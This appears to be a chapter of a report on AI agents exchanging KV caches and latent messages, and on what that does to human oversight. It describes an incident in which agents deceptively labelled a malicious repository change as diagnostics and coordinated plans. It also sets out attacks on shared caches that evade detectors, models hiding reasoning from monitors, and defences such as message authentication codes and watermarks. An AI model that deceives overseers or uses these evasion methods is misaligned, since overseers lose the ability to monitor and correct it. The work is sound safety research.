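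The agents did better when they had separate observations. Some of their sandboxes reset without warning, and an early theory was that a shortage of memory caused the resets. The theory lost support when other agents reported resets while they had plenty of memory. When one agent predicted the time of the next reset from a supposed pattern, others soon reported that the prediction was wrong. These agents were mostly copies too, but each had seen something different. Even so, another agent later persuaded several others to hurry their plans because of a wave of resets that never came.

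We can calculate how much a second opinion is worth. Suppose that two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability $p$, and that their errors have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p=0.1$ and independent errors, both copies are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. If the correlation is 0.6 (a value chosen only for illustration), both are wrong 6.4% of the time and both are right 86.4% of the time. When they agree, they are then wrong 6.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single copy.

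More copies don't solve the problem. If $n$ of them make estimates with correlated errors of equal size, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. For 700 copies with a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.7.

METR ran into this difficulty in its own investigation, because the AI agents that read the transcripts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it harmless diagnostics. The AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.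 METR found no sign that either analyst lied, but it couldn't rule this out.

A reviewer from a different model family would probably share fewer of these errors, but it can still make them if it starts from the same notes. A better check on a written finding is to run its code or test its claim against something the writer hasn't seen, as the agent that had its real flag did.

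## Messages people cannot read: tampering, monitoring and decoding

Investigators could reconstruct the July 2026 incident because the agents had written down their reasoning and messages. If the agents had exchanged KV caches instead, the transcripts would have shown that something passed between them, but not what. Developers who replace text with internal state therefore need another way to find out what their agents send each other and whether anyone has tampered with it.

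### Why a readable record matters

The main safety argument for text comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper endorsed by Hinton and written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. A model's *chain of thought* is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour, which are often explicit. The paper's examples include "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

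Some of this openness may be a habit that later training could remove. But on hard enough tasks, a transformer has to write down intermediate results, because information inside the network moves only upwards, from each layer to the next. It can return to the bottom only through a token the model writes. A model with 28 layers, for example, can't do a calculation that needs more than 28 layers in a row without writing down an intermediate result. People can usually read that result because the model learned to write from human text.

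Latent thoughts remove this limit. A LatentMAS agent can generate up to 80 of them in a row. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, that allows about 2,900 layers of computation without any written text.

A cache that a model fills only by reading text is less of a concern. It doesn't let the model do extra reasoning without writing it down, and a monitor with the text has everything that went into the cache, provided the sender really computed the cache from that text.

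Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could also lose readable reasoning in other ways. Training that rewards only correct answers might let the text drift away from ordinary English, and training that rewards reasoning for looking good might teach models to hide things. They ask developers to measure how well monitors can follow their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them before adopting a new architecture.

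### Forecasts and current use

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which unreadable messages are normal. In March 2027 of the scenario, a fictional company lets its models pass hidden states back to their own early layers, which *AI 2027* calls *neuralese*. The models' long-term memory becomes a store of vectors instead of written notes, and all the agents that work for one person, company or type of job can share a store. Researchers who want to know what the agents are thinking have to ask them for a translation or try to interpret the vectors themselves.

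AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, suggests that no leading company had yet put neuralese into its best models, and that the reason was inefficient training. A model can practise predicting every token of an existing sentence at once, because all the inputs are known in advance. With neuralese, each input depends on a hidden state that the model hasn't computed yet, so training has to go through the sentence one token at a time. The scenario expects better methods to make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027. But it also says that AIs might still be reasoning in mostly honest English when they first automate AI research, which would make misaligned goals much easier to notice.

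Efficiency gives developers a reason to move away from text. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) note that human speech carries about 39 bits per second, a rate suited to human listeners rather than machines. They describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents recognised each other as AIs and switched from English to modem-like sounds. Software that implements the protocol can decode those sounds, but latent thoughts have no designed protocol to look up. Xie and Alanwar argue that models don't need language as their internal representation, but accept that giving it up makes models harder to audit.

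We have no good evidence that any deployed product passes latent messages between agents. The experiments with LatentMAS and similar methods use research prototypes and open models, and companies don't have to disclose how their agents communicate. But much of the necessary infrastructure already exists, since large serving systems store KV caches and move them between machines.

### When one agent's cache is malicious

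In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) tested what a dishonest agent could do to a team that shares KV caches. Each of several specialists reads a different part of the evidence on a question, then sends a coordinator a short written statement and its full KV cache, including five latent thoughts. The coordinator answers from the caches. In a comparison team, the coordinator gets only the written statements.

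The researchers used Qwen3-4B and 65 questions from HiddenBench, a test in which no specialist sees all the evidence. They made one specialist malicious for each question. The text team faced comparable interference with that specialist's written statement:

| What the malicious specialist did | Correct with caches (%) | Correct with text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.3 | 23.1 |
| Argued for a wrong answer | 23.1 | 32.3 |
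| Replaced its latent thoughts with noise | 0.0 | 29.2 |
| Enlarged its latent thoughts | 0.0 | 30.8 |
| Reversed the signs of its latent thoughts | 35.4 | 27.7 |

One bad cache among about four was enough to make the coordinator fail on every question. This may be because oversized keys can produce oversized attention scores, so that one cache outweighs the rest. By contrast, a coordinator that reads text can ignore a garbled statement. On 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, enlarged latent thoughts again reduced accuracy to zero for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Noise reduced accuracy to zero for Qwen3-4B, but only from 52% to about 36% for Qwen3-8B.

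The text team oddly did better with a malicious specialist than without one, but the gaps are at most six questions and may be due to chance. The text scores show no sign of damage, though a test this small could miss a moderate amount. The comparison between the text and cache teams also isn't quite fair, because an agent that can rewrite a cache has more access than one that can only write false statements. When the specialist merely argued for a wrong answer, the fall in the cache team's accuracy could have been chance, although the coordinator gave the attacker's chosen answer on 27 of the 65 questions.

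### Which defences helped

Brito and Baquero first had a verifier read the specialists' written statements and exclude any specialist that looked unreliable. This helped little, because a plausible statement can accompany a corrupted cache. With noise or enlarged thoughts, accuracy recovered only to about 15%. When specialists argued for a wrong answer, the verifier rejected 33 of 65 dishonest statements and 89 of 188 honest ones, which is hardly better than chance.

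Excluding any specialist whose cache contained unusually large numbers compared with the others' worked much better. This check caught every case of noise and enlargement, rejected no honest specialist, and restored accuracy to 34% and 39%. But the researchers also built an attack that kept the numbers at a normal size, and it passed the check every time and cut accuracy to 7.7%. A detector trained to recognise malicious caches also failed when the attack was designed to evade it, doing slightly worse than excluding a specialist at random.

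This stronger attack required full access to the coordinator's weights and had to be prepared separately for each question. Versions prepared without that access did much less harm, so a company that keeps its weights secret has some protection, and more than an operator whose agents all run an open model.

The most reliable defence was an ordinary one from cryptography, a *message authentication code*. The sender and the receiver share a secret key $k$, and the sender attaches a short code $t$ to its cache:

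$$t=\text{HMAC}\big(k,\ \text{sender},\ \text{session},\ \text{model},\ \text{statement},\ \text{hash of the cache}\big)$$

The receiver recomputes the code from the data it receives. If anyone has changed even one number in transit, the codes won't match, and an attacker without the key can't produce a matching one. In Brito and Baquero's tests, the check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. They ran most of these checks on stored records of the caches and tested changes to individual numbers separately. The coordinator could leave out a rejected cache and answer from the others, which brought accuracy on HiddenBench back to 34%.

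The code protects a cache only after an honest sender has produced it. A malicious specialist with its own key can attach a valid code to a malicious cache.

### A watermark inside the cache

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the check into the cache itself. A secret key picks 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value vector, and a pattern of signs $\sigma_j$, each +1 or −1. The program adds a small amount $\alpha$ to a chosen number $v_j$ if its sign is positive and subtracts it if the sign is negative. To find the mark, a checker who knows the pattern multiplies each number by its sign and takes the average:

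$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sigma_j\,(v_j+\alpha\sigma_j)=\alpha+\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\sigma_j v_j$$

The $\alpha$ remains because $\sigma_j^2=1$, while the original numbers mostly cancel out because they are unrelated to the pattern. KVMARK scales the result into a score and accepts a cache that scores above 0.01. Over 1,500 transfers between Qwen3-4B agents, the lowest score with the right key was 0.291 and the highest with a wrong key was 0.007. The mark had no significant effect on the agents' accuracy. If the secret also depends on the question, an attacker can almost never reuse an old cache for a new question (1 success in 500 attempts).

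KVMARK is therefore good at detecting a cache from the wrong source. It is much less clear that it would catch changes to a genuine one:

| What happened to the cache | Score | Agents' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.307 | 92.4 |
| Harmless compression to 8 bits per number | 0.296 | 93.0 |
| Mild noise in the values | 0.291 | 0.0 |
| Targeted change to keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4 |
| Heavy noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0 |

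Beheshti and Xu report 100% detection under all of these attacks, where "detection" means that the checker still found the mark. The program would have accepted all the altered caches because they scored above 0.01. An operator could instead look for a drop below the usual score, but the targeted change lowered the score by only 0.005, which is less than the normal variation between transfers, and harmless compression lowered it by more. By comparing each cache with its original, the researchers identified exactly which layers an attacker had changed. A receiver without the original would have to rely on typical scores for each layer. A message authentication code would reject all these changes, including compression after the sender had computed the code.

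KVMARK can detect when an agent in the middle of a chain throws away its input and invents a replacement. Each agent adds to the cache it receives, so the first agent's mark should still be there at the end unless a later agent has replaced the cache. In tests, the planner's mark turned up in 500 of 500 normal runs but in at most 5 of 500 runs with a replacement.

The current version is slow. Marking and checking a cache takes about 0.38 seconds for 14 tokens, and the time grows in proportion to length. A typical message from LatentMAS's first agent has 340 positions and would take about 9 seconds at that rate, which would cancel the time saved by not writing text. Beheshti and Xu expect that generating the sign patterns on the graphics chip would make it much faster.

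Even a perfect version of either method would establish only a cache's *integrity*, meaning that it came from the stated sender and nobody has changed it since. Neither method tests whether the sender was honest, so an agent can form misleading latent thoughts from its input, mark them correctly and pass every check.

### What text leaves out

The case for text is weaker if text doesn't show what models are doing. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is an incomplete record. A model can do some of its reasoning in hidden states, so harmless-looking text doesn't prove that the model has no harmful plan. A future model that knows about the monitor might also hide its reasoning on purpose. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that developers track whether a reader can follow the text and how much of the reasoning it covers.

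A written message contains everything that one agent sent to another, whereas a chain of thought leaves out part of how a model reached its answer. A monitor may still misunderstand the message. The agents of July 2026 wrote messages that outsiders could hardly follow, and in subliminal learning, number lists pass on a trait that no reader can find. But the monitor can search the full message later and show it to an unrelated model. The oversight argument is therefore stronger for messages between agents than for a model's private reasoning.

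### How far people can decode internal state

If a monitor could translate caches into text, agents could use latent messages, which are faster, and people could still oversee them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate reasoning that people can't follow. It also recommends testing what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning, since a monitor that reads text would miss those.

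Besides LatentMAS's debug mode, other methods can recover parts of the content. A classifier like Wenzel's can find only the concepts it was trained to detect. Jha and colleagues partly recovered emails from their embeddings, but embeddings are easier to decode than latent thoughts because developers train them to represent what a text is about.

An operator could also load an intercepted cache into a separate copy of the receiver and ask what the sender had read or was planning. Cheng and colleagues did something similar when they asked a receiver about invented facts that only the sender had read. But the operator would have to think of the right questions, and a malicious cache could mislead the copy just as one misled Brito and Baquero's coordinator.

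It's also hard to know whether a translation is complete. A decoder could produce fluent text that leaves out information a monitor needs, and latent thoughts have no original text to compare it with. Researchers could test a decoder by planting known facts in a cache and counting how many it recovers. A high score would be weaker evidence that the decoder can recover plans a model formed for itself, particularly if the model had learned to get around the decoder.

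### Messages that are partly readable

In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in which each message consists of six latent vectors, which replace the agent's explanation, followed by a short conclusion in text. The model first learns to do this alone, using questions with written explanations. Training pushes its hidden state just before the answer towards the state it would have reached by writing out the explanation. Two agents then practise reading each other's vectors in simulated debates.

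The researchers compared HyLaT with two versions trained on the same data, one that wrote everything out and one that used only latent vectors until the last round. Three copies of Llama-3.2-1B debated questions from eight datasets for two rounds:

| Form of message | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 58.4 | 505 | 5.5 |
| Latent vectors until the last round | 56.2 | 57 | 0.7 |
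| HyLaT | 57.8 | 72 | 1.5 |

HyLaT was nearly as accurate as text and almost four times as fast. Its agents can also work with agents that use only text. Its main drawback is the training it needs. Without the practice debates, average accuracy fell to 43.6%, and 22% of the answers had the wrong format. Mou and colleagues tested only models with 1 and 3 billion weights, and HyLaT doesn't yet run on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

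The researchers looked for meaning in the vectors and found that those from different datasets formed separate groups. A monitor might use these groups to tell that a message is about medicine, but not what the agent concluded or why. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the latent part "remains opaque".

HyLaT also leaves an agent's reasons unreadable and puts only its conclusion in text, but a monitor looking for bad intentions needs the reasons. Nothing guarantees that the text and the latent part agree. In Brito and Baquero's tests, the written statements looked normal while the caches beside them were corrupt. It would be safer to keep plans, reasons and requests in text and use the latent part for bulky material that a monitor can get elsewhere, such as a long document that both agents are allowed to read.

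### What a monitor could check

The possible remedies give a monitor very different things to work with:

| Remedy | What a monitor can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring text | Every word that passed | Hidden meanings and unwritten reasoning |
| Logging and signing caches | Who sent each cache, and whether it changed on the way | What the cache means |
| Decoding caches | The content that the decoder recovers | Everything else in the cache |
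| Limiting connections | Which models exchanged internal state | What they exchanged |

Requiring text is the only remedy that lets a monitor read the whole message with existing tools. Text takes more time and computation, but latent messages have so far been only slightly more accurate on standard benchmarks, so developers who require text would usually lose little besides speed. The case for caches is stronger when each agent holds different evidence. In Brito and Baquero's tests without an attacker, the team sharing caches answered 45% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and the team sharing text answered 24%, although the text team was restricted to short statements.

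Brito and Baquero's team sent about 279 megabytes of caches per question, so logging the caches for a million questions would take 279 terabytes. An operator could instead save each agent's instructions and input, then recompute a random sample of the caches with the same weights. If the agents generate their latent thoughts without random choices, the recomputed caches should match the originals apart from rounding. Comparing them would catch an agent that had signed a falsified cache, which neither the authentication code nor KVMARK can do. It wouldn't reveal a harmful plan that the unmodified model had formed by itself, because the recomputed cache would contain the same plan.

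An operator can most easily limit which models connect when the models were trained separately, because someone has to train and install an adapter for each direction. The operator can keep a list of approved adapters and test each one. Copies of the same model need no adapter, so the software that runs them has to enforce the limit. It is well placed to do so, because an agent normally produces only tokens and can't reach its own cache. The agents of July 2026 could improvise a message board out of folder names, but they couldn't have exchanged caches unless someone had built a channel for it or they had broken into the servers they were running on.
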